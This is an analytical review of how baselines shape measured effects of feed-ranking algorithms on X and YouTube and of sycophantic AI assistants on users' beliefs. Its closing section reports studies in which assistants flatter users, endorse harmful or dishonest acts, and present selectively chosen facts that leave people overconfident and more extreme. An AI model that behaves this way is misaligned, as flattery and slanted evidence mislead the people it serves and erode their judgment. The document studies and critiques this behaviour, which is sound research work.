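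Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which cut them off from both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Leaving in 2018 reduced a measure of political polarization, and leaving before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump. This support is modest. The 2018 measure included how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which leaving Facebook could change directly, and the 2020 result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. Leaving a platform also changes much more than whom a person follows.

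### Whether the two groups would respond alike

The persistence explanation needs a further assumption, because people had chosen their original feed themselves. Selecting the chronological feed on X took some effort, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated (63% versus 56%), and used X more for news.

Suppose there is no history dependence. People who choose the chronological feed pay close attention to politics, and their opinions move by 5 points when their feed changes. People who keep the default feed skim it, and their opinions never move. A switch-on test would again show an effect of 5 points and a switch-off test an effect of 0, even though nothing had persisted.

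Gauthier and colleagues checked this explanation as far as their data allowed. They reweighted each group to match the other's social and demographic characteristics, and the results held. They also used participants' characteristics to predict who would begin on the chronological feed. People's reactions varied with the feed they had actually been using, but not with their predicted chance of beginning on the chronological one. Age, education and similar characteristics are therefore an unlikely explanation. Traits that the survey did not measure remain possible, and the researchers mention autonomy and the desire for control, which could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

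The levels in the table fit persistence quite well. After seven weeks, newcomers to the algorithm had nearly the same priorities as people who had used it all along (42.5% and 43.3%), and nearly the same view of Zelensky. If long-term users had never reacted to the algorithm, this similarity would be a coincidence, which is possible because the groups may have differed before either saw a ranked feed.

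A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, then switch it off again for a random half of them. All of these people would have chosen the same feed at the start, so any lasting difference between those switched back and those never switched would have to come from the exposure. Twitter's holdout also kept users' own choice of feed from affecting the comparison, by assigning new accounts at random, but Huszár and colleagues used it to measure politicians' reach, not users' opinions. A switch-on test still has limits. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that the experiment provides no information about people new to X. Many participants who began on the chronological feed may also have used the ranked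 one in earlier years. If so, their starting point of 40 in the example was already too high.

### A baseline that contains part of the effect

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how far inherited follow lists can distort a chronological baseline. Suppose a user's chronological feed would have contained 15 conservative posts in every 100 if she had never used the algorithm, roughly the level implied by the 60% increase. After seven weeks on the algorithm, she has followed new accounts and her chronological feed contains 24. The average participant's ranked feed had a share of conservative posts 2.9 percentage points higher than their chronological feed, after the researchers adjusted for differences between users and surveys. If that holds for her, her ranked feed contains about 27.

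An auditor who records both of a user's feeds on the same day finds a difference of 3 points. Compared with the feed she would have had without the algorithm, the difference is 12. The auditor misses the other 9 points because they are already in the baseline, where they look like the user's own choice. The estimate of 9 is imprecise, but adding even its lower limit of 2.6 would nearly double the measured difference.

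Her chronological feed is thus a contaminated baseline for what the algorithm has done to her over time. Using her follow list from before she used the algorithm would remove the contamination but introduce another error, because she would have followed some new accounts even without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues' comparison with people who stayed on the chronological feed is useful because those people's follow lists also had seven weeks to change.

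Judging by the switch-off result, someone who turns ranking off today will probably not change her opinions much in the next seven weeks. To undo more of the algorithm's influence, she might also have to unfollow accounts, which participants were not asked to do in either experiment.

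## Separating what the algorithm pursues from what users want

Suppose a woman follows a colleague who posts ten times a day, with nine posts about gardening and one angry post about politics. She finds the gardening dull and enjoys the politics, but Twitter only lets her follow the whole account. Ranking software learns which posts she reads and starts showing her mostly the angry ones. Her timeline is now angrier than a chronological one, but also closer to what she would have chosen if she could pick individual posts.

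Milli and colleagues point out that comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can't show whether the algorithm is serving what users want. A chronological feed reflects whom people follow, but following is a crude way to express a preference. If the ranked feed contains more anger, the objective may have pulled it away from what the user wants, or the ranking may have met a demand that she had no other way to express. The measured amplification would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers also need a baseline feed made of what she would choose deliberately.

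### A timeline built from users' answers

An attempt at such a feed was part of the audit in which 806 Twitter users judged posts from their own ranked and chronological timelines. Participants saw the posts in a mixed order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

The ranked posts were more hostile toward the opposing political side, made readers feel worse about it, and expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. In the ranked timelines, 62% of political posts expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological ones. People rated the ranked political posts lower than the chronological ones, which suggests that ranking had not merely uncovered a taste for angry politics. They also said no to 22% of the ranked political posts, compared with 16% of the chronological ones. Across all subjects, they said no to 13%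 of the posts in each timeline, so the difference was specific to politics.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person. They scored every post 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest of the roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. If E, C and S are the average values of some outcome in the engagement-based, chronological and stated-preference timelines, then

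E − C = (S − C) + (E − S)

The first bracket is the change that users' own answers would also have produced, and the second is what engagement-based ranking adds beyond that. The appendix by Milli and colleagues contains the figures needed to calculate both, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Whole effect (E − C) | Endorsed part (S − C) | Remainder (E − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | 0.473 | 0.110 | 0.363 |
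| Hostility toward the opposing side | 0.236 | 0.045 | 0.191 |
| Partisanship | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.202 |
| Readers' feeling toward the opposing side | −0.171 | −0.099 | −0.072 |

Users' stated preferences account for about a quarter of the extra anger and a fifth of the extra hostility. They account for more than half of the worse feeling toward opponents, and the researchers found no significant difference in that feeling between the engagement-based and stated-preference timelines. The audit therefore supports the claim that Twitter showed people angrier posts than they asked for, but gives much weaker support to the claim that ranking made them feel worse about their opponents than their own choices would have.

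The endorsed part is also less definite than it appears in the table. Engagement-based ranking had supplied about half of the posts in the pool used for the third timeline. Ten posts drawn at random from that pool would have had about 0.24 standard deviations of extra anger, roughly midway between the two original timelines. The third timeline had 0.11, so selecting posts by people's answers reduced the anger, and what remained may reflect the posts available rather than any wish for anger. If people could have chosen from everything posted by the accounts they followed, the endorsed part might have been zero or negative.

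How ties are broken matters even more. People said yes to nearly two-thirds of the posts, so more than ten must often have tied for the top score. In a variant, Milli and colleagues broke ties against posts that expressed hostility toward the other side. Users were just as satisfied, rating it 1.12 standard deviations above the chronological timeline, compared with 1.11 for the original version. But hostility was 0.25 standard deviations below the chronological level instead of 0.05 above it. The same answers are compatible with either amount of hostility, so an analyst who reports one "endorsed part" has chosen a tie-breaking rule, perhaps without noticing.

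The original stated-preference timeline may have given people a more one-sided feed. It was less hostile than the engagement-based timeline almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Posts attacking the reader's opponents made up 33% of its political posts, compared with 34% under engagement-based ranking and 17% in the variant. Engagement-based ranking had doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%, and ranking by stated preferences could remove such posts. It is unclear how much people would lose, since many of the opposing posts in this small pool were there because they were provocative, and people might have welcomed civil ones.

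### Problems with asking people

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than statements, since people may say one thing and do another, or give the answer they think a researcher wants. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the tendency to please the researcher by having 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a news feed for an invented person. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed, and the participants found them more satisfying. Designing for someone else reduces embarrassment, but people may choose more high-mindedly for a stranger than for themselves. The researchers also excluded volunteers whose behaviour already matched their stated wishes, so the interviews can't show how common a mismatch is.

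Users' answers about single posts don't establish what they want from a whole feed. Someone might say yes to each of ten angry posts and still not want ten in a row. Kim and colleagues note that nobody can ask users about every item, and that answers about a few are hard to generalize. Past ranking may also have shaped what users want, as it shapes whom they follow. Even sincere wishes can be a poor guide to harm. Users of assistants often like flattering replies, and the Twitter users tolerated hostility as long as it was aimed at someone else.

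One alternative is to ask users about their general values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with those expressed in posts from accounts they followed. A language model labelled the posts for 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The study used rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones. Users' own ordering of the values had an average correlation of +0.302 with how often the accounts they followed expressed each value, but −0.150 with how strongly X's ranking amplified it.

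This is directly relevant to the woman and her colleague, because both figures concern posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. On average, ranking slightly favored posts further from users' values, whereas one might expect the opposite if it simply gave them finer control. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and only −0.041 for Republicans, and a replication found a slightly positive figure for Republicans. But users may want to see posts that don't reflect their values. A man who cares deeply about kindness, for example, may open X for the arguments and look for kindness elsewhere.

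### When behaviour misleads the platform

A feed can fail to give users what they want even if its owner wants only to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the owner to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

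Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the reflective part still wants more with probability q, and otherwise is finished and gets nothing from further items. But with probability p the item appeals to the impulsive part, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Let v be the average value of an item while the reflective part still wants more, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. If impulse is independent of whether she is finished, these assumptions give

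expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The second term in each line comes from items she views after she has stopped wanting them. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. She views 11 items on average, for a net value of 4. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, raising p to 0.8, she views 14 items and the net value falls to 1. If it instead makes the content more satisfying, raising q to about 0.923, she also views 14 items, but the net value rises to 5.5. A platform that measures only session length will rate the two changes equally good. If it raises p to 0.9, the net value of a visit becomes negative, and engagement collapses after its earlier rise because her reflective part, which decides whether to visit at all, keeps her away.

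Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the user's reflective part as the real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as a psychological one. Their argument shows that more time spent on a feed is poor evidence that it gives users what they want, and that a harmful objective need not come from greed. It doesn't show that any particular feed is compulsive.

Epstein and colleagues looked for user behaviour that might mislead X about what users want. Over 24 hours, participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to argue. In X's 2023 weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore cause the software to show her more of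 them.

The explanation is plausible but based on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagements. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If the explanation is right, neither the algorithm nor the users are a sufficient cause on their own, since users write the replies and X decides how much a reply counts. X reduced the reply weight in August 2026, which offers a chance to check. An experiment that changed only that weight and held users' habits fixed would measure how much the objective contributes.

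### Imitating viewers on YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used records of what real people had watched, rather than asking people what they wanted, and investigated what would have happened if those people had left the choice to YouTube.

They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. For each history, four automated accounts replayed the first half. One then kept following the real person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Heavy far-right viewers accounted for 93 of the 125 histories but only 1.12% of all histories, because a representative sample would have contained too few of them to study.

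The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, from left (negative) to right (positive), with a standard deviation of 0.08. They subtracted the score of the accounts that followed recommendations from the score of the account that followed the person, and called the difference the user's preference. The three estimates in the first section equal 0.36 standard deviations for the top sidebar suggestion, 0.20 for random sidebar picks and 0.59 for random homepage picks. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos. For the top suggestion, it was about 0.06 larger for people with 20 more far-right videos among their first 60.

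Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. The experiment supports part of this. Accounts that only followed YouTube's suggestions ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched, and the gap didn't shrink over the 60 videos. If the suggestions alone had pulled heavy partisan viewers further toward the extremes than they were already going, the accounts' videos should have been more partisan than the real people's.

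The wider conclusion requires comparing people's real viewing with what they would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. The experiment lacks that comparison because the real people also had recommendations on the screen. Suppose a viewer's real path scores 0.20 and the path of a machine that takes whatever YouTube suggests scores 0.15. The experiment gives a "preference" of 0.05, the difference between the two scores, regardless of what she would have watched without recommendations. But recommendations made her viewing more partisan by 0.10 if she would have scored 0.10 without them, and less partisan by 0.05 if she would have scored 0.25.

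The user's first 60 videos raise the same difficulty, since earlier recommendations may have helped form the taste that the accounts imitate. The automated path is also an odd alternative, because hardly anyone clicks blindly. Viewers who let the next video autoplay come closest to doing so, and the result for the top suggestion is quite informative for them.

A second experiment shows more about how closely the software tracks demand. Accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person watches. After 30 to 40 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Those few can't be a response to what the account was currently watching, so the system can keep recommending a small number of videos that suit a taste the user has dropped.

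These results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after 2019, when the company changed its recommendations to reduce what it called borderline content, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the older system.

### How audits and viewing records can both be right

Earlier studies of YouTube seemed to contradict each other. In some, recommendations led automated accounts that followed them to more extreme videos, while records of real viewing showed that people mostly reached such videos through subscriptions and other websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues built the simulation described in the first section to show that these findings could both be right.

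Their explanation relies on how a "similar people also watched" recommender works. It can lead someone who clicks at random toward niche items, which happen to include extreme politics. Most people shown such an item ignore it because it is worth little to them, and the software then becomes less likely to recommend more. The researchers stress that this has nothing to do with the items being extreme, since videos about Japanese carpentry would behave the same way.

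As a baseline, they use what a person would consume if she chose from the whole catalogue according to her tastes. The expected share of a topic is

share = (total value to her of the topic's items) / (total value to her of all items)

In the simulated catalogue, 75 of 600 items (12.5%) are far-right. Suppose a user values each of these at 3 and every other item at 1. If she chose items in proportion to their value to her, 225/(225 + 525) = 30% of what she watched would be far-right. If 20% of what she watches with the recommender is far-right, the recommender has increased her far-right viewing compared with a random draw (12.5%) but reduced it compared with her tastes (30%). The taste baseline is a clear way to express "what users want anyway", but the values it requires are known only in a simulation. Real viewers can't survey a whole catalogue, and the model also assumes that the user's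 tastes stay fixed.

The simulation doesn't explain the later YouTube result. Its blind clickers saw a growing share of far-right items, whereas the accounts that blindly followed YouTube's recommendations ended up more moderate than the people they had imitated. The simulation measures change from the first step, while the experiment measures difference from a real viewer, and YouTube's recommender is far more complicated than the simulated one. Still, an audit with unrealistic users can correctly describe the recommendations and mislead about what people watch.

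One response is to give the automated accounts preferences. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes an audit of X in November 2024 that used 1,120 accounts, each controlled by a language model with a fixed description of an American's background and politics. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. X's ranked feed still contained more toxic and polarizing posts than the chronological one, so that result doesn't depend on accounts clicking without preferences. The ranked feed also amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning accounts, which is hard to explain as a response to each account's own politics. But a language model playing a role may not click as a person would, and using a chronological baseline doesn't solve the problem of finer control.

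Another response is to remove personalization for real people and watch what they do. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports an experiment on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, in which 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts and 6 million kept the personalized feed. The average user who received random posts saw 27% fewer toxic posts aimed at minorities, especially Muslims, in a month and spent 35% less time on the platform.

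The average combines opposite effects. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, the number they saw fell by 49%, from 38 to about 19. Among those who had seen the fewest, it rose from 10 to 13. Personalization had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't, as one would expect if it followed demand. Users with random feeds were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen one, and the heaviest consumers reported spending more time on other apps.

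Kalra infers that tastes are largely fixed, and estimates from a model that a 1% fall in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. The raw averages suggest tastes are less fixed, since sharing fell by 20% when exposure fell by 27%. Part of the drop in sharing came from people using the platform less. The model is meant to account for this, so the low estimate is reliable only if the model is. The experiment also recorded only people's behavior, which would look the same whether their taste for toxic posts was compulsive or one they would endorse on reflection.

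### Where the Twitter and YouTube studies conflict

It is tempting to read the Twitter audit as showing that algorithms push people toward extremes and the YouTube experiment as showing that they don't. Much of that contrast comes from what the researchers measured. On YouTube they averaged scores that run from left to right, so a left-wing video cancels out a right-wing one. On Twitter they measured how far each post was from the centre in either direction. The answers published by Milli and colleagues make it possible to calculate both for Twitter's political posts, on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right):

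| Users | Average leaning: chronological | Average leaning: ranked | Average distance from centre: chronological | Average distance from centre: ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | −0.48 | −0.40 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Right-leaning | +0.25 | +0.27 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Twitter's ranking showed left-leaning users more posts from the right, which counts as moderation by the YouTube measure, but it also made the political posts they saw more partisan by the Twitter measure. The same could have happened on YouTube, where a far-right viewer's average slant would fall whether the software offered him calm news or angry left-wing commentary.

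The two studies also use different baselines. The Twitter audit measures what ranking adds to a chronological feed and how much of that users endorse. The YouTube experiment compares a person's choices with the algorithm's suggestions. Both results could hold on a single platform if its ranking showed people angrier posts than they wanted while some of them sought out worse ones.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count whatever a person watched beyond the machine's path as her preference, including anything she watched on impulse and regretted. Milli and colleagues count what she says she wants, and conclude that deliberate choice can't fully explain what the algorithm showed. If a viewer keeps watching conspiracy videos and wishes she didn't, the first approach attributes her viewing to her, while the second attributes it to the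 objective of an algorithm that learned from her clicks. So the YouTube researchers want companies and critics to pay more attention to the supply of and demand for problematic videos, while the Twitter researchers want platforms to give more weight to what users say.

Data from one platform could narrow this disagreement. Researchers could hide YouTube's recommendations from a random group of consenting viewers for several months, and ask everyone in the study which videos they were glad they had watched. The group without recommendations would supply the missing baseline, and the answers would distinguish the viewing people endorse from the rest of what they watch.

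## Baselines for assistants that may amplify what users believe

A woman refuses to lend her brother money, they quarrel, and she asks an AI assistant whether she was right. It replies that she was protecting herself. Afterwards, her confidence that she was right is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. It would have been 65 if she had asked a friend, 55 if she had asked an assistant built to be candid, and 75 if she had spent a sleepless night going over the quarrel by herself. The assistant made her more confident than the friend or the candid assistant would have, but less confident than she would have become alone.

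Belief amplification occurs when an assistant makes a user more confident in a belief she already held, or makes that belief more extreme. Measuring it requires a baseline, but an assistant has no equivalent of the chronological feed, because it writes each reply for the prompt it receives instead of ordering existing items. Without the training that turns a language model into an assistant, the model would be a program that continues text, and any replacement training would introduce its own tendencies. "The same assistant without the sycophancy" therefore becomes a definite alternative only when someone specifies what it would have written instead.

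Researchers have compared assistants with human advisers, models told to disagree, chats about an unrelated topic, randomly drawn evidence, and no advice.

### What other people would have replied

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 models with human judgments. They measured how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The researchers also selected 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and readers voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act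 47% of the time.

The article's main result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. For the requests for advice, the figure is 48%. A 48% increase on people's rate of 39% would normally mean 58%, but the figures seem to be percentage points, because the article's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%, and 48, 51 and 47 average 49. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice.

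The headline also combines different kinds of baseline. The 39% is a measured human rate. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts that had lost the vote, although some readers may well have sided with the poster. If 15% of readers did, the models' rate would be 36 points above the readers' rate instead of 51. For the harmful statements, the article gives only the models' rate, so the implied baseline is that nobody should endorse them.

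Reddit users may also be unusually harsh. Cheng and colleagues checked this by using judgments from online crowdworkers as an alternative baseline, and they report that the result held, so the finding probably does not depend on one forum's habits. But crowdworkers are strangers too, and a woman who has quarrelled with her brother is more likely to ask a friend, who may take her side as readily as the assistant does. Strangers' judgments are therefore a reasonable standard for what an adviser ought to say, but a poor estimate of what she would have heard without an assistant.

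### A model that disapproves

Those comparisons concern only what assistants write. To find out what the replies do to people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit readers had blamed the author and the model GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that approved or disapproved. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise mend matters. The table gives the difference that approval made:

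| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% after an approving reply. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones.

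Every figure in the table is the difference between approval and disapproval. In the live chats, people's sense of being right was about 25% higher after approval than after disapproval, so the group averages must have been roughly 5.2 and 4.2. If these people would have rated themselves 4.2 without any chat, the approving model caused the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, the approving model changed nothing and the disapproving one lowered their rating by a point. The experiment is compatible with both, and with anything in between.

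Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which also shows how hard it is to build a neutral assistant. The missing baseline matters less for the imagined quarrels, because readers had already judged the author to be wrong, so a lower rating is arguably more accurate. In the live chats, the model had only the participant's account of a real quarrel. Some participants may have been in the right, and persuading them otherwise would not have improved their judgment.

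### A conversation about pets

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and includes a group that could serve as a middle point. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design of the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with a chatbot told to question them, and a third with a chatbot that had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

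*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Comparing only these two chatbots, as Cheng and colleagues did, would have shown a difference in extremity of about 5 points. Measured against the control group's conversation about pets, a little over half of that difference comes from validation and the rest from disagreement. The split may be different for quarrels, but it shows how much of an apparent effect of sycophancy can come from the comparison group.

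The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to what the researchers predicted. We therefore can't assume that the result for deliberate sycophancy applies to an ordinary assistant.

Using a chat about pets as the baseline controls for the novelty of talking to a machine and the time spent doing it, but not for the effect of thinking about gun control, which might harden people's views even without a chatbot. The questioning chatbot also made people think about gun control, and their views softened, so thinking about the subject can't fully explain the hardening.

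In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy, selective facts and validation. Some chatbots supplied facts that supported or challenged the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one did. Iyer reports no difference between the two when they supplied no facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but selective facts changed the attitudes. Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that they didn't notice the selection.

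A balanced chatbot is another possible middle point. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people, in which 31% changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, 33% after one that reinforced their view and 59% after one that opposed it. The similar results for the balanced and reinforcing chatbots are only weak evidence that reinforcement is harmless, because each group had fewer than 30 people. Counting changed opinions also misses people who kept their opinion but became more certain of it, which is the likely effect of sycophancy.

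### Evidence chosen without regard to the user's belief

If an assistant harms users by selecting facts that suit them, the natural baseline is evidence that was not selected that way. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what would happen to a perfectly rational person who gets selected evidence without knowing it was selected.

The person has seen some data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot her current guess, h\*. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws its next example from the process that really generates the data. A sycophantic one draws an example that would be typical if h\* were true. She treats the example as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

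p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

If people state each hypothesis as often as its probability suggests, their average belief after a sycophantic example is exactly what it was before:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

As a group they have learned nothing, but individuals become steadily surer of whatever they guessed.

Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and consider two rules, "even numbers rising by 2" and "any even numbers". They give the narrow rule an 80% chance, but the broad one is true. Every example of the narrow rule rises by 2, as does one in ten examples of the broad rule. Eighty people guess the narrow rule. The sycophantic chatbot shows each of them a sequence that rises by 2, such as 8-10-12, and their confidence in the wrong rule rises from 80% to 98% (0.8/0.82). Of the 20 who guess the broad rule, 18 see a sequence that rules out the narrow one, and 2 see one that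 rises by 2 and also become 98% sure of the wrong rule. The average belief in the narrow rule across all 100 people is still 80%. An unbiased chatbot would have shown about 90 of them a sequence that ruled it out.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and the model GPT-5.1, using the same starting numbers and the rule that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, each person saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot's instructions varied:

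| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the default chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. The default group became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. Batista and Griffiths call the two groups' discovery rates statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is large when both rates are below 10%. The difference between the default chatbot and random sequences is better supported. People who received random sequences were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1% did), and those who left may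 have been struggling. Even if all of them are counted as failures, about 25% of the group would have found the rule, roughly four times the default rate.

Contradicting the user produced half the discovery rate of random sequences. What a user sees from a chatbot that always contradicts her depends on her guess, just as it does with one that always agrees. This is a reason to be wary of treating a disagreeing model as the neutral alternative to an agreeing one.

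The random baseline is available here only because the researchers invented the rule; nobody can draw a random sample of the truth about a quarrel between a brother and sister. The task also made people unusually dependent on the chatbot, since they couldn't test a sequence of their own or look anything up. Every group received new sequences from a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than seeing only 2-4-6 would have, since most of them might have missed the rule anyway.

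### No advice at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides that comparison for a different set of tasks. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as splitting money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or choosing how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to choose straight away, talk for about three minutes to a chatbot prompted to resemble ChatGPT, or talk to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

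The ordinary version was measurably sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The ordinary version also tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

To measure amplification, Conlon and Schwardmann took the difference between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes people further the way they were already going, this gap widens. The published estimates imply these gaps, in standard deviations:

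| Model | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.08 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it. The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in only one, a decision about the price of coffee.

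The verdict on the more sycophantic GPT-4o depends on the baseline. Compared with no advice, it moved people 0.12 standard deviations away from their initial leanings. Compared with the ordinary GPT-4o, it left them 0.05 closer to those leanings, a difference small enough to be chance. For both models together, however, extra sycophancy widened the gap by a highly significant 0.18 compared with the ordinary chatbot. For GPT-5.2 alone the increase was about 0.3, although even the sycophantic GPT-5.2 did not widen the gap significantly compared with no chat.

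Whether an assistant appears to amplify beliefs also depends on which outcome is measured. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the right choice lay on a particular side. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic version widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings by 0.12 standard deviations but hardly changed the gap in their choices. Belief amplification includes a rise in confidence, so this version did amplify beliefs compared with no advice, but an analyst who looked only at decisions would have missed it. The ordinary version widened neither gap.

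Whether a narrower gap is a benefit depends on the task. Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.10, but that estimate falls to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjust for differences between people and tasks. The other 23 tasks had no correct answer. If a generous person gives a stranger less after talking to a chatbot and a stingy one gives more, their choices have converged, but neither has necessarily chosen better.

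Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot narrowed the gap by conveying information. It favoured the user's side, but 38% of the considerations it raised did not support that side, and someone deciding alone might not have thought of them. Convergence was stronger in conversations with more objective facts and weaker where more of the considerations supported the user. It was unrelated to how long people chatted, which counts against the idea that they converged just because they had paused to think. These correlations within the experiment support the explanation but don't prove it.

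### Whether the results conflict

One group of researchers finds that sycophantic chatbots entrench people and another that a sycophantic chatbot moderates them. Before treating this as a contradiction, we have to compare what the participants did:

| Study | Baseline | Task | Contact with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | a disapproving reply | judging one's part in a quarrel | one reply, or eight turns |
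| Rathje and colleagues | a chat about pets | discussing a divisive political issue | one short conversation |
| Batista and Griffiths | random examples | guessing a number rule | three rounds |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | no chat | making economic and social choices | about three minutes per decision |

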